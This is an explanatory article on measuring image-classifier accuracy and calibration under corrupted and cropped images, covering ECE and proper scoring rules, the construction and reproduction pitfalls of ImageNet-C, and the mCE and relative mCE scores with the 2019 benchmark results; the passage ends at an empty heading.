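# Testing image classifiers on corrupted and cropped images: accuracy and confidence

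## What a test on degraded images measures

An image classifier is a program that picks a label from a fixed list for the object in a photograph. Researchers train and compare many classifiers on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. The standard version, used in *Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021), has 1,000 categories, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images that developers keep out of training. Most validation images are sharp, well lit and framed around the object.

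Images from cameras in everyday use can be grainy from low light, blurred by camera shake or obscured by fog, and they often show only part of an object. A test on degraded images starts with labeled photographs, damages them in a controlled way, and records how often the classifier still gives the right label and how much probability it assigns to its answers. The probability matters because other parts of a system can act on it. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when the vision network cannot confidently tell whether the road is clear.

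### From scores to confidence

For each image, an ImageNet classifier computes 1,000 numbers, one per category. These scores, or logits, can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score for category $k$, the probability of that category is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. The category with the largest probability is the classifier's prediction, and that probability is its confidence. With three categories and scores of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier predicts the first category with a confidence of 0.84.

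The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows. A standard classifier has no output for "none of these", so it still labels a photograph of a bare wall as, for example, a dog breed or a kettle. With 1,000 classes, its confidence in that label cannot fall below 1 in 1,000. The formula also does not guarantee that predictions made with a confidence of 0.84 are right 84% of the time, so this has to be measured.

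### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of OOD input. One is an altered image of a class the classifier was trained to recognize, such as a foggy photograph of a beagle. The other is an image of an object outside the classifier's 1,000 categories, for which no available label is correct.

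Statisticians call the foggy photograph of a beagle a case of covariate shift, which means that the inputs look different but the right label for any given input stays the same. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines it as a change between training (tr) and test (te) in the distribution of images, $P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x)$, but not in the distribution of labels given an image, $P_{tr}(y|x) = P_{te}(y|x)$. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. *ImageNet-OOD* includes ImageNet-C among its covariate-shift datasets. ImageNet-C is a copy of the ImageNet validation images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The arrival of new classes is called semantic shift.

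Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found no consensus on whether covariate-shifted images count as out-of-distribution (OOD). The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) counts a blurry dog as in-distribution because the right label is still "dog", whereas *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats every type of corruption as a separate OOD family. This confusion causes practical problems, since a system should reject an unknown object but still recognise a beagle in fog. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky applied a zoom to a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's prediction did not change, but the image's rank under two OOD detectors dropped by 38.4% and 39.6%. From here on, "out-of-distribution" means altered images of known classes.

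Damage of this kind also differs from an adversarial attack. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions, $\mathbb{E}_{c}[P(f(c(x)) = y)]$, where $f$ is the classifier and $c$ is a corruption such as fog. Adversarial robustness is worst-case accuracy, $\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$, where $\delta$ is a small change, within a size limit $b$, chosen to fool that particular classifier.

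### Calibration and how to score it

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Formally, $P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1, where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ is the true label and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence. A classifier is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy and underconfident if it is lower.

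No finite test set has enough predictions at exactly 0.8 to check the definition directly, so the usual measure sorts predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the groups, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

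Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in group $m$ and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Published work often uses 15 groups. The following example, with invented numbers, uses three groups and 100 images.

| Confidence range | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.67 | 60 | 0.90 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
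| Below 0.33 | 10 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.11. Over all 100 images, average confidence is 0.71 and accuracy is 0.64, a difference of 0.07. The ECE is larger because it uses absolute gaps, so the underconfidence in the bottom row doesn't offset the overconfidence in the other two. Absolute gaps also don't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, so anyone worried about confident mistakes also needs to compare average confidence with accuracy.

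A low ECE is also easy to get. Replacing all 100 confidences in the example with 0.64 puts every prediction in one group, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.64, so the ECE is zero. The predicted labels stay the same, but the confidences no longer show which predictions are more likely to be correct.

Even a program that ignores the images can have an ECE of zero. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images of each of its 1,000 categories, so a program that gives every category a probability of 0.001 and always answers "beagle" has a confidence of 0.001 and an accuracy of 0.001. *JUCAL* (2026) makes this objection to ECE in general terms, and *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) adds that reporting true probabilities can result in a worse score. In one of its examples, a forecaster who reports the true probability of each event gets a measured ECE of at least 1/3, while one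 who always reports 0.5 gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

The standard remedy is to report a score that depends on the probability given to each image's true label. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the true label $y$. The Brier score for each image is the sum of the squared differences between each category's probability and its ideal value (1 for the true label, 0 for the rest). Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities.

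The Brier score also accounts for resolution, which ECE leaves out. Ovadia and colleagues explain that the score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how mixed the labels are, reliability is the penalty for poor calibration, and resolution measures how far predictions depart from the overall class frequencies. The program that always answers "beagle" has a reliability penalty of zero, but its resolution is also zero.

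Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried the overwriting trick on a vision transformer that was 85.14% accurate on clean ImageNet images. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as the confidence of every prediction on the other 40,000. The ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, far below the 2.59% that a genuine correction method achieved. However, the NLL more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45, and the Brier score rose from 0.227 to 0.275. The NLL rose so much because the predicted category gets a probability of 0.85 and the other 999 share 0.15. When the prediction is wrong, the true label therefore gets only about 0.00015, and the negative logarithm of such a small probability is large.

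Neither the NLL nor the Brier score can fully replace ECE. A few confident mistakes can dominate the NLL, and a change in either score reflects both calibration and accuracy, which usually falls on damaged images. Brier scores can also mislead because papers define them differently. Chidambaram and Ge add the squared errors over the categories, while the formula in Ovadia and colleagues' paper also divides by the number of categories, which makes the result a thousand times smaller on ImageNet.

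### When the label survives the damage

All of these scores compare the classifier's output with a label, on the assumption that the label is still right. That is a fair assumption for most corruptions, because a person can usually still see a beagle through fog or noise that covers the whole picture. But a crop removes part of the picture. It may leave half a dog, which is still plainly a dog, but it may also leave only an ear, which could belong to any of several breeds, or only the lawn.

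A cropped image can lose the object that its label names. Developers routinely train ImageNet classifiers on random crops that cover between 8% and 100% of the photograph, and each crop keeps the photograph's label. Yun and colleagues compared such crops with boxes marking the labelled object and estimated that 8% of the crops miss it entirely. Other crops show a different object instead. In one of their examples, a photograph labelled "ox" also contains a barn and a fence, which are both ImageNet categories.

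Crops like these may not fit the definition of covariate shift, which requires the relationship between input and label to stay the same. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that this property can disappear when the inputs carry less information than before. For example, a full photograph may be enough to identify a beagle, but a crop that shows only a corner of the lawn is not, even though its label in the test set is still "beagle".

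The distinction between corruptions and crops is not sharp, though. In the human studies behind *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025), people's accuracy stays high under mild to moderate occlusion and then drops towards chance, so a light crop may leave accuracy unchanged. A heavy corruption can destroy as much evidence as a severe crop, and Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the corruptions in ImageNet-C as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing".

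*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats corruption as a continuous scale, from 0 for the untouched image to 1 for the loss of all visual information. It uses answers from 7,718 human participants to see how much is still recognisable as corruption increases. This is probably the right way to think about corruption, and it gives a practical way to test whether a label has survived, by showing people the damaged image and asking what they would call it. However, the scale works only for changes to pixel values, so it cannot be used to rate a crop.

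### What confidence would be right?

A classifier's confidence is usually expected to fall as its accuracy falls on corrupted images. Ovadia and colleagues want a classifier that is calibrated on clean images to stay calibrated on shifted ones, so that its users can see its confidence drop. The right level of confidence depends on the classifier. A person who can see the beagle through the fog has no reason to hesitate, and a perfect classifier would also have high confidence. A classifier that gets only 40% of foggy images right should have an average confidence of about 0.4 on them because of its own limits, not because the images are ambiguous.

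When a crop leaves only a dog's ear in the frame, a better classifier can't recover the rest of the dog. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, argue that the best possible output for an image that has lost information this way is a distribution over everything that could have produced it. For the ear, that might mean dividing the probability among a few breeds. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, propose using the distribution of labels that qualified people would give as the target in such cases.

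The choice of target labels can determine whether a correction appears to improve calibration. Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which one cluster of points has one label with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. They then corrected a classifier's confidence in the standard way, using only the majority label. The expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but worsened from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn in the true proportions.

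A crop that shows only lawn is an even harder case. Suppose 5% of the lawn-only crops in a test set come from photographs of beagles. If the original labels count as the truth, a classifier that answers "beagle" with a confidence of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, and it has learned something real about where beagles tend to be. If the label should describe what is in the crop, any probability on "beagle" is a mistake, and so is every other answer the softmax allows. The definition of calibration works equally well with either kind of label, so it provides no basis for choosing between them.

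## Building the corrupted test set

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by running image-processing functions over the ImageNet validation photographs. They applied 15 types of corruption at five strengths, called severities, to produce 75 altered versions of each photograph, or 3.75 million test images in total. Each version keeps the label of the original photograph.

### From photograph to test image

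A program first prepares each ImageNet photograph in the usual way. It shrinks the photograph until the shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers. This removes about 43% of the area of a 500 × 375 pixel photograph, so even the "clean" version of a test image is a crop.

One of the 15 functions then alters the pixels in the square, at a strength that depends on the severity. The program saves the result as a lightly compressed JPEG. JPEG compression discards some detail, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage.

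Many of the functions use random numbers because real fog and camera noise vary even at the same intensity. For example, each foggy image in ImageNet-C has its own cloud pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the finished files, so everyone who downloads them tests on the same images.

Each function has five fixed settings, one per severity, and at a given severity it applies the same setting to every photograph. Severity levels are comparable only within one corruption. For example, AlexNet, an older network that Hendrycks and Dietterich use as a baseline, gets 43.5% of clean images wrong. Its error averaged over the five severities is 56.5% under brightness changes but 92.3% under impulse noise.

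### The fifteen corruptions

YAMLE, a Python library, includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code. The settings below are the ones it lists for ImageNet-sized images. The code puts each pixel's red, green and blue values on a scale from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (the maximum).

Three of the corruptions are types of noise. Gaussian noise imitates a camera in low light by adding a random amount from a bell curve to every colour value. Shot noise imitates the fluctuations caused by light arriving in discrete particles. It replaces each value with a random count from a Poisson distribution, so bright areas fluctuate most. At severity 5, a white pixel gets an average of only three counts per colour. Impulse noise sets random colour values to 0 or 1, producing coloured specks like those caused by bit errors. It affects 3% of values at severity 1 and 27% at severity 5.

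The four blurs spread each pixel's colour over its surroundings. Defocus blur imitates an out-of-focus lens by averaging the pixels within a disk, whose radius grows from 3 pixels at severity 1 to 10 at severity 5. Frosted glass blur smooths the image slightly, swaps pixels with neighbours up to four pixels away, and smooths it again. Motion blur smears the image along a line at a random angle, as happens when a camera moves quickly. Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards the object. It averages the image with enlarged copies, the largest of which is 10% bigger than the original at severity 1 and 30% bigger at severity 5.

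The weather group consists of snow, frost, fog and brightness. The snow function scatters random white flakes, stretches them into streaks and lays them over a paler version of the photograph. Frost imitates ice on a lens or window by adding part of a picture of frost. At severity 5, the frost picture has a weight of 0.75 and the photograph 0.6. Fog adds a random cloud pattern and scales the sum back into the normal range, which at severity 5 leaves the photograph with about a quarter of its contrast. Brightness imitates changes in daylight. It raises every pixel's brightness by 0.1 at severity 1 and 0.5 at severity 5, with the result capped at 1.

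The corruptions in the digital group are more varied. Contrast reduction pulls every pixel towards the image's average colour, as poor lighting can. Elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. Pixelation shrinks the image and enlarges it again, which imitates a low-resolution picture on a larger screen. JPEG compression saves the image at a very low quality setting. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds off the detail within each, so strong compression leaves visible squares.

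### Four corruptions in formulas

For one colour value $x$ between 0 and 1, Gaussian noise and contrast reduction are

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + \sigma z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x' = m + c\,(x - m)$$

Here $z$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $m$ is the average of that colour over the whole image. The clip function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

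Pixelation and JPEG compression act on the whole image $X$:

$$X' = \mathrm{enlarge}_{224}\bigl(\mathrm{shrink}_{\lfloor 224r \rfloor}(X)\bigr) \qquad \text{and} \qquad X' = \mathrm{decode}\bigl(\mathrm{encode}(X, q)\bigr)$$

The subscripts give the side length in pixels after each step, and $q$ is the JPEG quality setting. YAMLE's copy of the code has these constants for ImageNet-sized images:

| Corruption | Constant | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
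|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Contrast | Share of contrast kept, $c$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Pixelation | Relative side length $r$ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| JPEG compression | Quality $q$ | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

A pixel with a red value of 204 out of 255 has a value of 0.80 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the random draw for Gaussian noise is $z = 1.2$, the new value at severity 1 is 0.80 + 0.08 × 1.2 = 0.896, or about 228. At severity 5 the sum is 0.80 + 0.38 × 1.2 = 1.256, which the function clips to 1, or 255. A draw of −1.2 at severity 5 would give 0.344, or about 88, so two identical neighbouring pixels can end up at 88 and 255.

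For contrast reduction, suppose the average red value of the image is 0.50. The same pixel moves to 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.62 at severity 1 and to 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.515 at severity 5. A darker pixel that starts at 0.20 moves to 0.485 at severity 5. The two pixels start 153 steps apart on the 255-point scale and end about 8 apart.

Anyone who knows $m$ and $c$ can reverse the contrast formula exactly, so information is lost only when the result is stored. At severity 5 the full range of red values fits into about 13 of the 255 steps, so rounding to whole steps merges many shades, and the final JPEG compression can erase some of the faint differences that remain. Pixelation loses information directly. At severity 5 it reduces the image to 56 × 56 pixels, so every block of 16 pixels becomes a single colour.

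### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

Under Hendrycks and Dietterich's rules, developers may train a classifier on ImageNet and any other training data, but they should not train it on the 15 test corruptions, because it would then appear more robust to corruptions in general than it is. The rules allow standard changes to training images, such as cropping and mirroring, and distortions outside the test, such as uniform noise. Researchers who train on the test corruptions should say so clearly.

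Developers still need some corrupted images to choose between versions of a model. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for this purpose, one for each group:

- Speckle noise adds more noise to brighter pixels.
- Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, in which nearer pixels count for more.
- Spatter puts drops of rain on the lens at severities 1 to 3, and mud at severities 4 and 5.
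- Saturate changes the strength of the colours. It drains them at severities 1 and 2 and exaggerates them from severity 3 upwards, so its severities are not steps along one scale.

The extra corruptions are a weak safeguard, because some of them closely resemble test corruptions. For this reason, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) warn in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that the extra corruptions would not work well as an independent check. Speckle noise, for example, is close to shot noise. For a white pixel at severity 5, the standard deviation before clipping is 0.60 for speckle noise and 0.58 for shot noise. A developer who tunes a model on speckle noise is in effect also tuning it on shot noise, one of the 15 test corruptions.

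### Smaller versions

Running a classifier on 3.75 million images takes time, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also published smaller sets. Tiny ImageNet-C has 200 of the classes, with images of 64 × 64 pixels. CIFAR-10-C applies the corruptions to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100-C does the same with 100 classes. Other researchers have made similar sets, such as *MNIST-C* (2019), which applies its own 15 corruptions to images of handwritten digits.

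The smaller sets use different constants for the severities. In YAMLE's copy of the code, Gaussian noise at severity 5 has a standard deviation of 0.38 for ImageNet-C, 0.18 for Tiny ImageNet-C and 0.10 for CIFAR-10-C. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C therefore falls between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. The JPEG quality at severity 5 is 7 for ImageNet-C but 40 for CIFAR-10-C. Milder settings suit small images, where each object covers few pixels, but they mean that "severity 5" results from different sets are not comparable.

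The file formats differ too. CIFAR-10-C comes as plain arrays of pixel values, without the extra JPEG compression of ImageNet-C.

### Published files and fresh corruptions

Instead of downloading the files, a tester can apply the functions to clean images during the test. The images stay in memory and never go through the final JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer the published files because using them makes results consistent, according to their code's instructions, which are reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*.

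Results can differ greatly between images corrupted in memory and the published files. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that an Inception v3 network trained on Gaussian noise classified 57% of images correctly when Gaussian noise at severity 5 was added in memory, but only 10% in the published files. For one photograph, its prediction changed from "space shuttle" with confidence 0.99 to "submarine" with confidence 0.52, although a person can hardly see a difference between the two images.

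Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 67.5% on images corrupted in memory to 40.3% on the published JPEG files. An ordinary Inception v3 network's accuracy fell much less, from 40.3% to 36.6%. The noise-trained network had probably adapted to the fine texture of uncompressed noise, which JPEG compression changes.

The choice can also change which network scores higher. On fog at severity 1, the ordinary network was more accurate than the noise-trained one when the fog was added in memory (67.3% to 65.1%), but less accurate on the published files (61.3% to 62.9%). The paper attributes the differences between the two versions to compression. Image size could also contribute if the tests used the standard 224-pixel files, because Inception v3 normally takes 299 × 299 pixel images.

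Mintun and colleagues, who apply their corruptions in memory, add that the effect is strongest for corruptions with fine detail. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the two versions as separate tests and includes both for 18 corruptions. Testing both versions is safest, and a study that uses only one should at least state which.

### Other ways to get a different test

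Different versions of a software library may resize, blur or compress an image slightly differently. According to Ecosyste.ms, Hendrycks and Dietterich's code specifies exact versions of six libraries, including Pillow 5.0.0 and OpenCV 3.4.2.16. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, offers an ImageNet-C regenerated with fixed random numbers, so that it comes out the same each time. But the notes for version 3.1.0 of this dataset record corrections to the order of cropping and resizing and to the file encoding, so results from the earlier version may not match later ones.

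Adapted code can differ more. YAMLE's copy has a new motion blur function that avoids a library the original needs. Its frost function stops with an error on any image larger than 64 pixels, and its fog function accepts only side lengths that are powers of two, which excludes 224. Skipping the functions that fail changes the average. Using new random numbers matters less, because small random differences mostly cancel out over 50,000 images.

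Image size matters because many of the constants are in pixels. A blur with a radius of 10 pixels can hide a dog's face in a 224-pixel image but only soften it in a 1,000-pixel one. Larger images also lose less when shrunk by the same factor, as *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) points out. Shrinking an image after adding noise weakens the noise. If a tester adds Gaussian noise of severity 5 to a 448-pixel image and then halves its side length by averaging blocks of four pixels, each new pixel averages four independent draws. Ignoring clipping, this halves the standard deviation from 0.38 to 0.19, about the level of severity 3.

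PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a package for corrupting one's own photographs, avoids this problem by specifying images of exactly 224 × 224 pixels. The tutorial for TorchUncertainty, another Python library, corrupts a 256-pixel square and then crops it to 224. The pixels have the same scale as in ImageNet-C, but the results differ slightly because, for example, the average colour in the contrast formula includes a border that the crop removes.

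The published ImageNet-C files are already the right size for most classifiers and can be used directly. A common mistake is to resize and crop them again. Many testing programs automatically enlarge an image to 256 pixels and keep the central 224. For an ImageNet-C file, this keeps only the central 196 × 196 pixels of the original square, or 77% of its area, and the enlargement smooths the noise. The test then measures the combined effect of corruption and cropping.

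Saving the altered files as JPEGs compresses them a second time. If the tester cropped them first, the new 8 × 8 blocks may not line up with the old ones, a defect that *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020) mentions. A lossless format such as PNG avoids the second loss.

### Averages over different corruptions

Published averages may cover 15, 16 or 19 corruptions, depending on whether researchers include some or all of the four validation corruptions. The mean corruption error (mCE), the standard summary score for ImageNet-C, covers only the main 15. AlexNet's average error is 78.9% over the main 15 and 78.1% over all 19, but the difference can be larger for a model that is unusually good or bad at one of the extra four.

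Two averages over 15 corruptions may cover different corruptions. The CIFAR-10-C results in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* include speckle noise and Gaussian blur but leave out Gaussian noise and frost. The same paper reports that the ordinary Inception v3 network has an average accuracy of 45.0% when the corruptions are applied in memory and 38.8% on the published ImageNet-C files. Those averages are not directly comparable, because three of the corruption functions would not run in memory. When studies report results for each corruption, readers can recompute the averages over the corruptions they share.

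### Is the object still recognisable at severity 5?

The strongest corruptions are the most likely to make the labelled object impossible to see. Leaving out severity 5 altogether would also remove usable images, because its effect depends on the corruption and the photograph. Contrast reduction at severity 5 keeps a twentieth of the original contrast, while brightness at severity 5 may make a dark object easier to see. Shen and colleagues point out that the same increase in brightness can hide an object in a bright photograph and reveal one in a dark photograph. A white dog on snow could disappear at a severity that leaves a black dog on grass clearly visible.

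A classifier's accuracy gives some evidence about what information survives corruption. The noise-trained Inception v3 network correctly classified 57% of images with severity-5 Gaussian noise added in memory, while random guessing among the 1,000 categories would get 0.1% right. Most of those images must therefore still contain useful evidence, although some of it may come from the background. The network's training would disqualify it from an ordinary ImageNet-C comparison, but that doesn't matter here.

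Low accuracy, however, does not show that the evidence is gone. The same network classified only 10% of the published files correctly, though to a person they look almost identical. On severity-5 contrast reduction, the ordinary network's accuracy was 9.7% in memory and 3.4% on the published files, and we cannot tell from these numbers alone whether the images or the network caused the errors.

Human accuracy is a more direct test of whether a label is still valid after corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that people are not confused by many forms of snow, blur and pixelation, but they did not measure human accuracy on ImageNet-C. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), which predates ImageNet-C, people classified 92.9% of clean images correctly. Their accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, while the networks showed the opposite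 pattern. Blur may therefore be more likely than noise to make a label invalid, even where noise causes more classifier errors.

Shen and colleagues collected about 70,000 human answers on corrupted images. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 broad categories. No classifier they tested matched people at every level of corruption, from none to total, so at some levels people can still recognise objects that classifiers miss.

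These results do not settle whether severity 5 is valid. The study includes eight of the 15 test corruptions, but not zoom blur, snow, fog, contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation or JPEG compression. It also groups images by how much visual information they have lost, so it gives no separate figure for human accuracy at severity 5. Because the viewing time was short, the results may underestimate what people can recognise with a longer look, but the broad categories make the task easier than ImageNet's. For example, someone may see that a blurred animal is a dog but be unable to tell whether it is a beagle, as the ImageNet label requires.

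Newer test sets can measure human performance from the start, as *LAION-C* (2025) does for its six distortions. For ImageNet-C, a tester can report severity 5 separately and ask people to classify a sample of those images. The answer choices should include similar categories, such as other hounds for an image of a beagle, and a "cannot tell" option.

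## Scoring accuracy under corruption

A full run on ImageNet-C gives 75 error rates for a classifier, and the clean images give one more. The mCE combines the 75 into a single number by comparing them with AlexNet's error rates.

### Corruption error and mCE

A plain average treats an error rate of 70% the same on every corruption, although it would be better than AlexNet's on fog (81.9%) and worse on brightness (56.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a classifier's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's. If $E^{f}_{s,c}$ is the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error (CE) is

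$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mCE is the mean of the 15 corruption errors, and lower is better. Papers usually give both measures as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

AlexNet is only a common baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, which would make the mCE the plain average error. Testers don't have to run AlexNet themselves, because the 2019 paper gives its average error on each corruption, and *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists the same values to six decimal places. Those values apply to the published image files, so they are the wrong divisors for images corrupted in memory. Because such details vary between papers, *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) names the source of its AlexNet errors.

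### Relative mCE

A classifier may have a low error on corrupted images simply because it makes few errors on any images. To isolate the damage that corruption does, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative corruption error, which uses the rise in error over clean images:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \bigl(E^{f}_{s,c} - E^{f}_{\mathrm{clean}}\bigr)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \bigl(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\bigr)}$$

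The relative mCE is the mean of these 15 values. It is meant to credit a classifier that makes more errors overall but loses little accuracy when the images are corrupted.

### A worked example: ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise

ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassifies 23.9% of clean images, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Its corruption error on Gaussian noise is 80, which means that its average error over the five severities is 80% of AlexNet's. AlexNet's average is 88.6%, so ResNet-50's is 0.80 × 88.6, or about 70.9%.

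For the relative score, ResNet-50's error rises by 70.9 − 23.9 = 47.0 percentage points, and AlexNet's by 88.6 − 43.5 = 45.1 points. The relative corruption error is therefore 47.0/45.1, or about 104%. It is easy to mistakenly subtract the clean error only once from the total over five severities, which would give about 83%.

On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 makes a fifth fewer errors than AlexNet but loses slightly more accuracy from its clean-image level. The same happens over all 15 corruptions, where its mCE is 76.7 and its relative mCE is 105.0. Multiplying each of its corruption errors by AlexNet's error on the same corruption gives an average error of about 61%, compared with 78.9% for AlexNet. However, ResNet-50's error rises by about 37 percentage points from clean images, while AlexNet's rises by about 35.

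Although ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0, it loses less accuracy than AlexNet on five of the 15 corruptions, including fog (79) and brightness (62). It loses much more on elastic transformation (146) and JPEG compression (132), and without those two its relative mCE would be 99.8. Their scores are so high partly because AlexNet loses little accuracy on them, which makes the divisor small. AlexNet's error rises by 17.2 percentage points under JPEG compression and by 48.8 under impulse noise, so each extra point of error for ResNet-50 adds almost three times as much to its relative score for JPEG compression as to its score for impulse noise. Brightness has an even smaller divisor, 13.0 points, which magnifies ResNet-50's advantage there. Leaving out brightness as well gives 102.9. The safest reading is that the two networks lose about the same amount of accuracy.

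### What the 2019 tests found

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested several networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. In the table, "BN" stands for batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network during training.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
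| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 + BN | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE mostly fell along with the clean error, while the relative mCE stayed above 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement and that robustness itself had barely changed.

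DenseNet and ResNeXt, two later designs that combine more of a network's internal features, broke this pattern. ResNeXt-50's clean error was only one point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE was 8.5 points lower. DenseNet-121 did slightly worse than ResNet-50 on clean images but better on corrupted ones. The larger version of each design did better than the smaller one on both scores. Shrinking networks made them do worse on corrupted images. CondenseNet, a compact network, had an mCE of 80.8, and a smaller version had an mCE of 84.6.

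MSDNet and Multigrid, two networks that process an image at several resolutions at once, had mCEs of 73.6 and 73.3, even though their clean error of 24.6% was slightly higher than ResNet-50's. Changing the training images helped more. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs and copies of them repainted in various artistic styles had an mCE of 69.3.

Processing the images before classification gave mixed results. One method, a form of histogram equalisation, evens out the contrast in each small region of an image. Hendrycks and Dietterich trained an existing ResNet-50 for five more passes over images processed this way, and its mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5. Error on clean images fell only slightly, from 23.87% to 23.55%. The gain is small, and some of it could come from the additional training.

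Removing noise from the images worsened the mCE from 76.7 to 82.1. The researchers used non-local means, which replaces each pixel with an average of pixels that have similar surroundings, and set its strength from an automatic estimate of the noise in each image. They think the method probably also smoothed away fine detail in images that had no noise, which cancelled the gains on noisy ones. Testing only noisy images could have made the method look like an improvement.

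### Absolute or relative loss

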